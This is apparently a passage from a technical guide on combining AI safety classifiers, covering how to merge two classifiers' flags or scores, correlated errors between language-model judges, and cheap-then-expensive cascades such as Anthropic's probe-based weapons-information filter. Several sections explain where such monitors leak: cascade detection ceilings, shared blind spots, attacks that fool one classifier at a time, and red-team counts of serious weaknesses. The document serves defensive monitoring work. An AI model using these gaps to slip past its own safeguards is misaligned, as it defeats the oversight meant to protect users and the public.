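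Independence can be a good approximation even when the same person repeats the same test. *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening* (Ho, Bissell and colleagues, 2022) found that annual digital mammograms led to a false recall 8.2% of the time. It estimated the risk of at least one false recall over ten years at 56.3%, close to the 57.5% that ten independent tests at that rate would give. Exchanges in one conversation come minutes apart and usually stay on one subject, so their errors are probably more correlated than those of mammograms taken a year apart.

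False positives also fall unevenly across people, which an average does not show. In *Cumulative risk of false positive test in relation to breast symptoms*, the risk of a false positive after ten mammography visits was 45.2% for women with a history of a lump and 17.2% for women without one. Similarly, a pharmacist who asks about overdoses every working day may have exchanges wrongly blocked every week, even if the pipeline meets its 0.3% limit exactly.

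## Combining several classifiers for the same policy

The example service has a low-compute and a high-compute classifier for each policy, but so far it has used only the high-compute one to decide what to block. Either can catch a violation that the other misses. How much the pair improves on one classifier depends on the rule that combines their results and on how often they make the same mistakes.

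### The all-positive and any-positive rules

Doctors often have two test results for one patient, and medical statisticians have worked out the error rates of the obvious ways to combine them. The all-positive rule acts only if both classifiers flag the exchange, and the any-positive rule acts if at least one does. Suppose for now that the classifiers err independently. Among violations, a miss by one then makes a miss by the other no more likely, and the same goes for false alarms among harmless exchanges. With $Se_1$ and $Se_2$ for the detection rates and $a_1$ and $a_2$ for the false alarm rates, the combined rates are

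$$\text{all-positive:} \quad Se = Se_1 Se_2, \qquad a = a_1 a_2$$

$$\text{any-positive:} \quad Se = 1-(1-Se_1)(1-Se_2), \qquad a = 1-(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

Epidemiologists call $Se$ and $1-a$ the net sensitivity and net specificity.

In the example service, the low-compute classifier catches 98% of violations and the high-compute one 95%, so the all-positive rule catches 0.98 × 0.95, or 93.1%. It wrongly flags 0.005% of harmless exchanges, about 50 a day, compared with 998 for the high-compute classifier alone. The any-positive rule misses a violation only when both classifiers do, so it catches 99.9%. But it wrongly flags about 5.1% of harmless exchanges, or some 50,800 a day for a single policy, which is seventeen times the number the service may block under all twelve policies.

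Medical papers often call the any-positive rule "parallel testing" and the all-positive rule "serial testing", which is confusing because the names need not refer to timing. *Evaluation of Two PCR Tests for Coxiella burnetii Detection in Dairy Cattle* uses them for two ways of combining the same pair of results, one from a farm's milk and one from its dust. Other papers use the words to describe how testing proceeds. In *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) use "parallel" for giving everyone every test and "serial" for making later tests depend on earlier results. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* even describes a parallel protocol that uses the all-positive rule.

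An engineer who takes "parallel" to mean "at the same time" could easily copy the wrong formula. Timing does not affect the error rates. The all-positive rule blocks the same exchanges whether both classifiers always run or the one that needs more compute runs only when the other flags an exchange, but the second option saves compute.

### When the classifiers make the same mistakes

It is a strong assumption that two classifiers trained on similar examples make errors independently, since both may well misclassify the same oddly worded request. Medical papers still commonly assume that tests are independent, partly because this simplifies the mathematics and partly because, as *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* points out, manufacturers don't usually report how their tests depend on one another.

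A covariance term corrects the formulas. Let $c_+$ be the share of violations that both classifiers flag, minus the share that independence predicts, $Se_1 Se_2$. Let $c_-$ be the same difference for harmless exchanges. The corrected rates, which *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* applies to tests for a bowel disease in sheep, are

$$\text{all-positive:} \quad Se = Se_1 Se_2 + c_+, \qquad a = a_1 a_2 + c_-$$

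$$\text{any-positive:} \quad Se = 1-(1-Se_1)(1-Se_2) - c_+, \qquad a = 1-(1-a_1)(1-a_2) - c_-$$

If both terms are positive, the any-positive rule catches fewer violations than expected under independence, and the all-positive rule raises more false alarms. *Evaluation of the comparative accuracy of the complement fixation test, Western blot* describes both losses for tests of glanders, a disease of horses. These losses are partly offset because the all-positive rule also catches more violations and the any-positive rule raises fewer false alarms.

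The covariance has limits. Two classifiers cannot jointly flag more violations than the one with the lower detection rate flags by itself. And if one misses 2% of violations and the other 5%, their misses cover at most 7%, so both must catch at least 93%. Whatever the dependence,

$$\max(0,\; Se_1 + Se_2 - 1) \;\le\; Se_{\text{all}} \;\le\; \min(Se_1, Se_2)$$

$$\max(Se_1, Se_2) \;\le\; Se_{\text{any}} \;\le\; \min(1,\; Se_1 + Se_2)$$

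The same bounds hold for false alarms, with $a$ in place of $Se$. For the example service they give:

| Rule | Detection if independent | Possible range | False alarms if independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-positive | 93.1% | 93% to 95% | 0.005% | 0% to 0.1% |
| Any-positive | 99.9% | 98% to 100% | 5.095% | 5% to 5.1% |

Dependence between the classifiers can change detection by only about two percentage points, because both catch nearly everything. It can change false alarms much more. The all-positive rule could wrongly flag anywhere from 0 to 998 harmless exchanges a day, and the estimate of 50, which assumes independence, is near the low end. In the worst case, the lower-compute classifier flags every harmless exchange that the higher-compute one flags, so requiring both flags prevents no wrongful blocks.

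A correlation coefficient can understate this problem. The classifier that uses less compute flags fifty times as many harmless exchanges as the one that uses more, so the correlation between their false alarms cannot exceed about 0.14, even if the first flags every harmless exchange that the second does. A correlation of only 0.05 would raise the all-positive rule's false alarms from 50 a day to about 390.

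The company can measure this overlap without much labelling. Out of 100,000 exchanges of ordinary traffic, about 24 would trigger both classifiers if their errors were independent, and 19 of those would be real violations. If the false alarms overlapped completely, about 120 would trigger both, and reviewers can read that many in a day or two.

Independence seems least plausible when the same test is repeated. Fanshawe and colleagues analysed patients in Oxford who had taken a stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test detected nine of ten cancers and the second missed the same patient, so detection under the any-positive rule stayed at 90%, compared with the 99% expected under independence. Ten cancers are too few to prove much, but the study also included 1,299 patients without cancer. Of these, 13.6% had at least one positive result, rather than the expected 18.9%, because the same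 people tended to test positive twice. Asking one language model the same question in two slightly different prompts may be more like repeating a test than getting an independent second opinion.

### Ranking exchanges by likelihood ratio

The all-positive and any-positive rules are two of the sixteen ways to turn two yes-or-no results into a decision. The best ones depend on the likelihood ratio of each pair of results, which is the share of violations that produce the pair divided by the share of harmless exchanges that do. The table shows a day's results for one policy, again assuming independent errors.

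| Result | Violations | Harmless exchanges | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 186.2 | 50 | 18,620 |
| Only the expensive classifier flags | 3.8 | 948 | 20 |
| Only the cheap classifier flags | 9.8 | 49,830 | 0.98 |
| Neither flags | 0.2 | 946,772 | 0.001 |

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, gives a rule for using such a table. For any limit on false alarms, flagging results in order of likelihood ratio, highest first, until the limit is reached catches the most violations. Swapping a flagged result for an unflagged one that adds the same number of false alarms can't catch more violations, because the unflagged one has a likelihood ratio no higher.

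Under a very tight limit, the best rule acts only when both classifiers flag, which is the all-positive rule. Under a looser limit, it also acts on exchanges that only the expensive classifier flags, which is the same as using the expensive classifier alone. Adding exchanges that only the cheap classifier flags gives the any-positive rule. Using the cheap classifier alone is never the best choice, because a flag that the expensive classifier doesn't confirm has a ratio just below 1 and so is no evidence of a violation.

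Compared with the compute-heavy classifier alone, the all-positive rule misses 3.8 more violations a day but avoids 948 wrongful blocks, or about 250 for each extra miss. When the service raised the compute-heavy classifier's threshold to fit twelve policies within 0.3%, it avoided only 68 wrongful blocks for each extra miss.

These results depend on the classifiers making independent errors. *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers* (Barreno, Cárdenas and Tygar) proves that the all-positive and any-positive rules are always among the best when errors are independent, but it also gives examples with dependent errors where neither rule is among the best. In one, a positive result from one classifier alone is stronger evidence than a positive result from both.

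This could happen in content moderation. Suppose the small classifier reacts mainly to the names of drugs, and all the large classifier's false alarms are pharmacists' questions that contain such names. An exchange that only the large classifier flags is then almost certainly a violation in disguised language, and the all-positive rule would let it through. Requiring the small classifier to agree helps only if it agrees less often on the large classifier's false alarms than on its correct flags.

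With only four possible results, a fixed rule also can't match an arbitrary limit exactly. Each policy's equal share of the allowance is 0.025%, which lies between the all-positive rule's 0.005% and the expensive classifier's 0.1%. Under the lemma, the best rule is partly random: block everything that both classifiers flag, plus a random 21% of what only the expensive one flags. The detection rate would be 93.5%. Fanshawe and colleagues note that in medicine, such schemes can give two people with identical results different diagnoses. This problem disappears if the classifiers report continuous scores, because the best rule is then a cutoff on the likelihood ratio, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021).

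### Averaging scores instead of counting flags

A flag discards most of the information in a score, since an exchange just above the threshold counts the same as one far above it. If a chart shows the low-compute classifier's score on the horizontal axis and the high-compute classifier's score on the vertical axis, their thresholds divide it into four blocks. The all-positive rule flags only exchanges in the upper-right block, and the any-positive rule flags all exchanges except those in the lower-left block.

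The likelihood-ratio rule's boundary usually slopes from the upper left to the lower right. The rule flags an exchange with a very high score from one classifier and a middling score from the other, even if the middling score is below its threshold. It may also pass an exchange whose scores barely exceed both thresholds.

A weighted average of the scores has a straight boundary of this kind. Whether that boundary is ideal depends on the scores. Many classifiers can output a logit, the logarithm of the odds that an exchange is a violation. By Bayes' theorem, an accurate logit is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio plus a constant that depends on prevalence. If two classifiers have accurate logits and independent errors, their likelihood ratios multiply, so their logits add. The best rule is then to rank exchanges by the plain average of the two logits.

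Unequal weights can correct for some departures from these conditions. For example, a classifier whose logits are all twice as large as they should be needs half the weight. *Transformation Discriminant Analysis for Constructing Optimal Biomarker Combinations* (Sewak, Siegfried and Hothorn, 2026) shows that a weighted sum is still ideal for correlated scores if they follow normal distributions with the same spread and correlation in both classes. Logistic regression is the usual method for finding the weights from labelled examples.

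If the scores are more closely correlated among harmless exchanges than among violations, the ideal boundary is curved, and its formula includes squares and products of the scores, which ordinary logistic regression leaves out. This difference in correlation could easily occur in moderation, where harmless questions about a sensitive subject might raise both scores while attackers find ways to fool one classifier at a time.

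The two-normal curve from the previous section gives a rough estimate of how much averaging could gain. The gap between the centres is 4.735 standard deviations for the expensive classifier and 3.70 for the cheap one, inferred from its figures. Suppose the errors are independent, each policy is allowed its 0.025% share of false alarms, and the company picks the best thresholds for each rule. The expensive classifier alone would then catch 89.5% of violations, the any-positive rule 93.4%, the all-positive rule 96.7% and the best weighted average 99.4%.

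Correlation quickly erodes that gain. If the scores have correlation $r$ within each class, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the two gaps, the gap for the best weighted average is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{d_1^2 + d_2^2 - 2 r d_1 d_2}{1-r^2}}$$

The weights in the table below apply to scores measured in standard deviations.

| Correlation between scores | Weight on the cheap classifier | Detection at 0.025% false alarms | Violations missed a day, all policies |
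|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 99.4% | 14 |
| 0.25 | 40% | 97.3% | 66 |
| 0.5 | 32% | 93.3% | 161 |
| 0.78 | 0% | 89.5% | 252 |

At a correlation of 0.78, the low-compute classifier adds nothing. Above that, the best formula would give it a negative weight, which few engineers would trust in a live system. Real scores probably don't follow normal curves this far into the tails, so the 99.4% is optimistic. Running both classifiers on everything would also exceed the compute limit. Still, the table suggests choosing a partner for the high-compute classifier based on how much their mistakes differ, as well as on the partner's accuracy.

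### A probe paired with a language model

The best evidence that such a partner exists comes from the probe experiments by Cunningham and colleagues, who compared three classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One was a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, the model being protected. The other two were separate language models, a small one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and an extra-small one about a third the size.

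The test set held about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract weapons information, all from participants whose attempts had never served as training data. A language model graded each response against a rubric to decide whether it was harmful. The team set every classifier and every combination to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chats, so that none could look better simply by refusing more. For each pair, they combined the logits as

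$$z = \alpha z_1 + (1-\alpha) z_2$$

and chose the $\alpha$ that let the fewest attacks through.

The probe and the small language model together let through the fewest attacks, far fewer than either did alone. Pairing the two language models helped only modestly, even though that pair takes more compute. The Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two classifiers rank the exchanges, was lower between the probe and the small language model than between the two language models. The theory predicts this pattern, which appeared even though all three classifiers learned from the same kind of data and the probe's training labels came from another fine-tuned classifier.

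The team chose $\alpha$ on the same exchanges they used to report the result, which inflates every pair's result. The bias is probably small, because $\alpha$ is a single number and equal weights did almost as well for the winning pair. The small number of successful attacks is a bigger limitation. The probe alone let through about 1.4%, which would be roughly 100 of the 7,000 exchanges, so differences between the better systems may come from only a few dozen cases.

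The correlations also cover only attacks, but the benefit of averaging depends on harmless exchanges too. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the language models did, and WildChat may contain few such requests. Anthropic built its production system around the combination, weighting the probe's logit by 0.55 and the small language model's by 0.45. The language model runs only on exchanges that the probe escalates.

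*LLM Safety From Within* (2026) found a similar but smaller effect with classifiers built on the internal representations of four open models from the Qwen and Llama families. Pairs from different families tended to outperform pairs from the same family. The best combination reached an F1 score, which balances precision and detection, of 87.7%, compared with 86.7% for the best single classifier. A small neural network trained on separate validation data combined the scores, so this comparison avoids the tuning problem.

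### Language models that err together

A company without access to a model's activations might instead buy second opinions from several language models, preferably from different developers. Unfortunately, those opinions overlap a great deal. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two responses was better and compared the verdicts with trusted labels. They expressed the overlap as an effective number of judges,

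$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges made from five open models had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. On a dataset about safety, they were worth 2.9.

Stronger models were more accurate on general questions, but they shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, yet their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. On the safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60, and the majority vote of the three was right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the average judge alone.

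A correlation of that size would remove most of the benefit of the any-positive rule. If two classifiers each miss 5% of violations, they would both miss 0.25% with independent errors, but about 2.9% with a correlation of 0.56. The correlation may not carry over exactly, because picking the better of two responses is a different task from applying a written policy.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found even more overlap in a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and their answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When they all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items.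 At the correlation Kohli measured, adding more models could not raise the panel above about 2.6 independent votes.

Some of those errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. But the amount of human disagreement on each item explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes reduced the shortfall by at most 11%, even with access to the correct answers.

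Using a different kind of model doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with cheaper, faster models built to make judgements. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of these specialised models, even when allowed to reason at length. The shared errors might come from similar training, overly literal reading or unwritten conventions that human raters follow. If a policy is ambiguous, every classifier that reads it may misapply it in the same way, and rewriting the policy would help more than adding a classifier.

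Mixing strong and weak models seems to work better. On the general dataset that Hossain and colleagues used, the errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. On the safety dataset, adding five open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 2.0 to 3.1 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 67% to 71%. On the general dataset, though, the weaker models made many more mistakes, and the three leading models from different companies did better by themselves, with 93% accuracy against 92% for the mixture.

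Test labels can also share the classifiers' errors. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a language model that grades other models' answers tends to accept wrong answers that match its own, which particularly favours models from the same developer. A company that uses a language model to label its test exchanges could therefore underestimate the miss rate of a classifier from the same family. The same risk applies to the rubric grader in the Anthropic experiment, since an attack that both the grader and the classifiers labelled harmless would not count as a success.

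### Finding the best combination from limited data

The Neyman–Pearson lemma assumes that the likelihood ratios are known, but the company has to estimate them from labelled examples. A few hundred violations may be enough for two classifiers, which have four possible combinations of results, but five classifiers have 32. If each of the five catches 95% of violations independently, all five would flag about 155 of a sample of 200 violations, and exactly four would flag about 41. The other 26 combinations would share about five violations, so their order in the ranking would depend mostly on chance.

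Barreno and colleagues tested the full ranking with five classifiers on four public datasets, none of them about content moderation. The combined rule did better than every individual classifier on test data, but they were unsure how well the method tolerates estimation errors. Combining twenty classifiers took under a minute, but they estimated that combining forty would take almost a year and a half.

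*The Statistical Assessment of Bayes-"sub"optimal Binary Machine Learning Classifier Risk* (Salako, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) calculates how far a supposedly optimal combination may fall short because training and validation data are limited. In tests on pneumonia diagnosis and defects in concrete, smoothed combinations consistently had the lowest expected loss from errors. Their advantage was greatest when one kind of error was much more harmful than the other, as is usually the case in a safety pipeline. But Barreno and colleagues got worse results when they smoothed their counts by adding one to each, so the benefit seems to depend on the method and the data.

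Averaging the logits is a sensible default for combining two classifiers. A weighted average has only one weight to estimate, and if both sets of logits are reasonably accurate, the weights can be equal, which leaves nothing to estimate. A more flexible formula should replace the average only if it performs better on labelled exchanges that were not used to fit it.

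## Screening with a cheap classifier before an expensive one

Running both classifiers on every exchange would use 1.1 units of compute for each policy, which is more than the example service's limit for all twelve policies combined. A cascade avoids most of that compute by running the cheap classifier on every exchange and the expensive one only on the exchanges that the cheap one passes on.

The idea predates language models. In 2001, Paul Viola and Michael Jones published a face detector that checked a very large number of small windows in each picture, almost none of which contained a face. Kramár and colleagues credit it with showing that a first layer that used little compute could quickly reject most of the negatives and leave the heavy computation for the doubtful cases.

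The pass rates of successive stages multiply. Suppose each of ten stages passes 99% of the faces that reach it and 30% of the other windows. Together they keep $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%, of the faces and $0.3^{10}$, or about six in a million, of the other windows. Ten weak stages thus make a good classifier, but their small losses add up to almost a tenth of the faces. A window without a face goes through only 1.4 stages on average. The engineer has to measure each stage's rates on the inputs that earlier stages passed, which are harder to classify than the original traffic.

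### What a cascade costs and what it can catch

Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the costs of one run of the first and second stage, and $e$ the share of traffic that the first stage escalates. The average cost per exchange is

$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2, \qquad e = (1-\pi)\,a_1 + \pi\,Se_1$$

Violations are so rare that the escalated share, $e$, nearly equals the first stage's false alarm rate. In the example service, $e$ is 5.02%, so one policy takes 0.1 + 0.05, or about 0.15 units of compute instead of 1. A cascade uses less compute than running the second stage on everything when $e$ is below $1 - c_1/c_2$, which is 90% here.

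The formula also matches measurements. *CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes a small cybersecurity model that can answer a question in one quick pass or by writing out a reply. When it reviewed records of AI agents for risky behaviour, the quick pass took 81 milliseconds, the written reply took 568, and 9.3% of the records needed both. The formula predicts an average of 134 milliseconds, close to the measured 133.

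With its one unit of compute, the example service could run cascades for six policies and catch about 1,117 violations a day. A single expensive classifier using the same compute would catch 190. Cascades for all twelve policies would need 1.8 units, which exceeds the budget. The twelve first stages would use 1.2 of those units, which is the reason to share one first stage across all policies.

Screening reduces detection because the expensive classifier never runs on content the cheap one clears. The cascade therefore can't catch more than 98% of violations, however good its second stage is. With the expensive classifier at its usual threshold, the cascade catches 93.1%, compared with 95% for that classifier alone.

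The company can recover much of this loss by lowering the expensive classifier's threshold. If the two classifiers err independently, the cascade wrongly blocks only 0.005% of harmless exchanges, a fifth of the 0.025% allowed for each policy. The expensive classifier can therefore flag 0.5% of harmless exchanges instead of 0.1%, which raises detection to 96.5% on the two-normal curve.

The table shows that the first stage should escalate less than the budget permits. In each row, the second threshold is as low as the 0.025% share allows, again assuming independent errors.

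| Harmless exchanges escalated | Ceiling set by the first stage | Cost per policy | Detection by the cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91.5% | 0.11 | 91.3% |
| 2% | 95.0% | 0.12 | 94.4% |
| 5% | 98.0% | 0.15 | 96.5% |
| 10% | 99.2% | 0.20 | 96.5% |
| 20% | 99.8% | 0.30 | 95.4% |

Escalating 10% of exchanges to the second stage instead of 5% uses a third more compute and barely improves detection. Escalating 20% lowers detection, because the second stage receives more harmless exchanges and the company has to raise its threshold for blocking to stay within the allowance for wrongful blocks. A very loose first stage is worth the extra compute only if that allowance has room to spare.

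### How much the two stages' false alarms overlap

These gains depend on the second stage rarely repeating the first stage's false alarms, but some evidence suggests that it often repeats them. *PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage that reads the deployed model's internal activations as it writes and sends whatever it flags to a separate reasoning model. On responses to Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions, the first stage alone would have blocked 0.215% and the reasoning model alone 0.144%. In sequence, they blocked 0.056%, about a quarter of what the first stage would have blocked alone.

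That is a clear improvement on either classifier alone, but if their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.0003%. The first stage had evidently flagged about 39% of the responses that the reasoning model would block. This estimate is rough because there were only 16 of those blocks, and some may have been justified.

With an overlap of 39% and the expensive classifiers at their usual thresholds, each policy in the example service would wrongly block about 390 exchanges a day, and all twelve together up to 4,700, against a limit of 2,993. The service stays safely within the limit only if the cheap classifier flags no more than a quarter of the expensive one's false alarms. If it flagged all of them, the expensive classifier would have to meet the 0.025% share on its own, and the cascade's detection would drop to about 88%. A company should measure the overlap before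 it loosens the second threshold.

The same paper shows the detection ceiling in practice. On a set of harmful requests and the responses to them, adding the reasoning model raised precision from 95.2% to 98.3%, but the share of violations caught stayed at 95.2%. Lin and colleagues call this ceiling "intrinsic to any cascade". The percentages are consistent with a test set of as few as 62 harmful items, in which case the reasoning model removed only two false alarms.

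They also report that the first stage cut calls to the reasoning model by 99.8%, which is the share of Alpaca responses it didn't flag. But Alpaca is unusually benign. Versions of the first stage built on smaller models flagged at most 0.24% of Alpaca responses but between 4.4% and 5.4% of those in WildChat. On traffic like WildChat, the first stage would still cut calls by about 95%, but the second stage would need more than twenty times the capacity it needs on Alpaca.

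### Rules for escalating and for merging the scores

So far the first stage has had a single threshold: it clears everything below and escalates everything above. Kramár and colleagues use two. With $f_p(x)$ for the first stage's score and $f_{LM}(x)$ for the verdict of a language model, their cascade returns

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \text{clear} & \text{if } f_p(x) \le \tau_1 \\ f_{LM}(x) & \text{if } \tau_1 < f_p(x) < \tau_2 \\ \text{flag} & \text{if } f_p(x) \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

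The upper threshold lets the system block the exchanges that the cheap classifier flags most confidently without running the expensive one. Suppose the example service set $\tau_2$ so that the cheap classifier blocked 0.005% of harmless exchanges outright. It would also block 42% of violations, including some that the expensive classifier would have cleared, and total detection would rise from 93.1% to 95.2%. Wrongful blocks would double to about 100 a day for each policy. Loosening the expensive classifier enough to produce the same number of wrongful blocks would raise detection almost as much, to 94.9%. The upper threshold also saves hardly any compute, because it removes only about 135 exchanges from a daily queue of 50,000. It would matter more on traffic where violations were common.

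To choose both thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with a system that sends every case to the language model. They then let the probe decide more of the cases, working up from the lowest scores and down from the highest. At each step, they choose the group of cases that adds the least error per language model call saved. Choices at one end don't affect the other until the two ranges meet, so this procedure finds the lowest achievable error for each number of calls.

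After escalation, the system can replace the first score with the second, which amounts to the all-positive rule in a cascade that escalates only flags. Or it can average the two, so that the first score still affects borderline cases. If errors are independent and 5% of traffic is escalated, averaging would raise the example service's detection from 96.5% to about 97.7% at the same rate of wrongful blocks. The first stage would have cleared nearly all the violations still missed. Averaging takes no extra compute, so it remains the sensible default here.

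The first stage can screen for a topic instead of for violations. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's first tier is a quick classifier that determines whether a text concerns biology, whereas their own first stage looks for attempts to get harmful content. Recognising a topic is easier, so the maximum detection rate is probably higher. The disadvantage is that every biology student's question also goes to the second stage.

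### Why uncertainty is a poor guide when violations are rare

Another common rule is to escalate exchanges that the first stage scores near the middle. This makes sense on a test set with as many violations as harmless exchanges, because the classifier could easily be wrong about those cases.

Escalating only the exchanges that the cheap classifier is unsure about can fail badly on live traffic. In the example service, an exchange that just reaches the cheap classifier's threshold has about one chance in 11,000 of being a violation. Two-thirds of all violations score below the point where that chance reaches one in two. If the service escalated only exchanges with a 10% to 90% chance of being violations, the first stage would clear 44% of violations as confidently harmless. Calling the expensive classifier is worthwhile even at one chance in 11,000 because missing a violation is so much worse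 than wasting a call, and a measure of uncertainty doesn't account for that difference.

Some systems define uncertainty relative to other traffic. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by McKenzie and colleagues that collects a batch of inputs and escalates a fixed number of those whose scores lie closest to the middle of the batch. The two classes meet there when half the inputs are positive, but when only one in 5,000 is positive, the inputs in the middle are ordinary conversations, and the method escalates those.

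### Escalating by the expected benefit of a second opinion

Pona and colleagues have a different objection to using uncertainty to decide which cases to send to the second classifier. An uncertain score from the first doesn't show whether the second would do any better. Some cases are hard for both, and the second can easily correct some of the first's confident mistakes.

They therefore define the delegation value of an input $x$ with true label $y$ as

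$$v(x,y) = P_\varepsilon(y \mid x) - P_\rho(y \mid x)$$

Here $P_\rho$ and $P_\varepsilon$ are the probabilities that the first stage (a probe) and the second stage assign to the correct label. Suppose the probe puts the chance of a violation at 0.2 and the second stage puts it at 0.9. If the exchange is a violation, the delegation value is 0.9 − 0.2, or +0.7. If it is harmless, the value is 0.1 − 0.8, or −0.7, and delegating would make the prediction worse.

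Nobody knows the true label of a live exchange, so the system has to predict the value. The researchers run both classifiers on labelled examples, calculate $v$ for each example, and train another small probe to predict it from the deployed model's activations. In use, both probes run on every input. The system calls the second stage when the predicted value exceeds a threshold $\lambda$, and the second score replaces the first. It can decide on each input without waiting for a batch.

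Setting the threshold $\lambda$ takes two steps, each with its own labelled data. The first step discards any threshold that is worse than another on both accuracy and number of calls. The second step uses Learn-then-Test, a statistical procedure, to keep only the thresholds shown to stay within a call budget at a chosen confidence level. It then picks the most accurate of these. A company can instead guarantee a minimum accuracy and minimise the number of calls.

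Pona and colleagues tested how well the method distinguishes high-stakes from low-stakes inputs in four datasets: chats about online harm, clinical notes, conversations between doctors and patients, and uses of software tools. The probes used the activations of Llama-3.2-1B. For the second stage, they tried a strong model, Gemma-3-27B, and a weak one, Llama-3.2-1B itself, which was prompted to classify the inputs and did worse overall than the probe.

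Two of their cases show how the rules differ. The probe correctly gave a low-stakes note about a wrist scan a score of 0.05. The uncertainty rule escalated the note because that score was near the middle of its batch, and the second stage wrongly scored it close to 1. The probe also gave a confident but wrong score to a request for help with damaging a car. The uncertainty rule did not escalate this request, but the delegation-value rule did, and the second stage corrected the score.

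The table shows the improvement over the uncertainty rule when each method could escalate up to 35% of inputs. AUROC measures how well scores rank positives above negatives, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance.

| Second stage | Gain in AUROC | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 4.0 points | 2.8 points |
| Weak | 4.4 points | 6.6 points |

With the strong second stage, nearly all of the gain came from predicting value. Using those predictions to fill a fixed quota in each batch, without a calibrated threshold, still improved AUROC by 3.8 points and accuracy by 2.8 points.

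The result for the weak second stage is more surprising. Replacing the probe's score with the weak model's made results worse on average in all four datasets, so a company might reasonably have discarded the weak model. But the delegation-value rule found a subset of each dataset where the replacement helped. The uncertainty rule failed to do this for clinical notes and doctor-patient conversations, where results got worse on average for the inputs it escalated.

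The new method also stopped calling the second stage when further calls no longer helped. With the weak second stage, it levelled off at about 35% of inputs even when its budget was 80%, whereas the quota method always sent the full 80%. If the second stage's output replaces the first's, a quota of 100% reproduces the weak model's own performance. Averaging the two outputs reduces the damage because it halves the effect of the second stage's judgments, both good and bad, but the company still pays for every call.

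When the researchers required at least 80% accuracy with 90% confidence, their procedure missed this accuracy target in 5.6% of 500 random splits of the data, compared with 43.6% for choosing the threshold by observed accuracy alone. But the safer procedure escalated 45% of inputs on average instead of 21%, and in about a third of the trials it found no threshold that it could certify.

It isn't clear how well this carries over to a service like the example. The four datasets held equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes inputs, and the value formula gives equal credit for correcting a miss and correcting a false alarm. Where harmless exchanges outnumber violations by 5,000 to one, a probe trained on that formula would mostly learn to predict which false alarms the second stage would fix. The company would need to multiply the value by a harm weight for violations and train on many labelled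 violations. The value is also hard to predict, since even with the strong second stage, the predicted and actual values had a rank correlation of only 0.33.

### Anthropic's cascade, stage by stage

The best-documented production cascade is the one Cunningham and colleagues built to block requests for weapons information. For each of the four systems they compared, the table gives the compute relative to the earlier filters and the number of serious weaknesses that paid testers found. A weakness counted as serious if testers could use it to get answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

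| System | Relative compute | Live traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier filters on inputs and outputs | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier reading whole exchanges | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a language model | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The first cascade used the two language models from the probe experiments. The smaller one, which used about a third as much compute as the larger, screened all traffic first. The team lowered its threshold until it flagged the vast majority of known attacks, and set the larger model's threshold so that, used alone, that model would flag 0.1% of ordinary chats. About 10% of traffic went on to the larger model.

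With the larger classifier's compute as the unit, the formula gives $1/3 + 0.10$, or 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share reported in the paper. Escalating even less would therefore have saved little, and the main way left to reduce the total was to use a first stage that needs less compute.

The final system replaced that first stage with a probe, which uses almost no compute. It escalated about 5.5% of traffic. The team ran it on live traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025, recording its decisions but not acting on them.

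Cunningham and colleagues report savings of 8, 40 and 100 times for the probe cascade, each relative to a different baseline. The 8-fold saving is relative to the cascade of two language models (27.8 / 3.5 = 7.9), and the 40-fold saving is relative to the single classifier that read every exchange (150 / 3.5 = 43).

Only part of that 43-fold reduction in compute came from the cascade, because the single classifier was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5 and the later systems used a newer model and a faster pipeline. If 0.43 runs of the new classifier use 27.8 units of compute on the table's scale, a full run uses about 64, and running it on 5.5% of traffic uses 3.5, which matches the reported figure. So the newer model and pipeline cut compute from 150 to 64, a factor of 2.3, and escalating only 5.5% of traffic cut it by a further factor of 18. The paper attributes a threefold reduction to the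 updated classifier, which doesn't fit its other figures as well.

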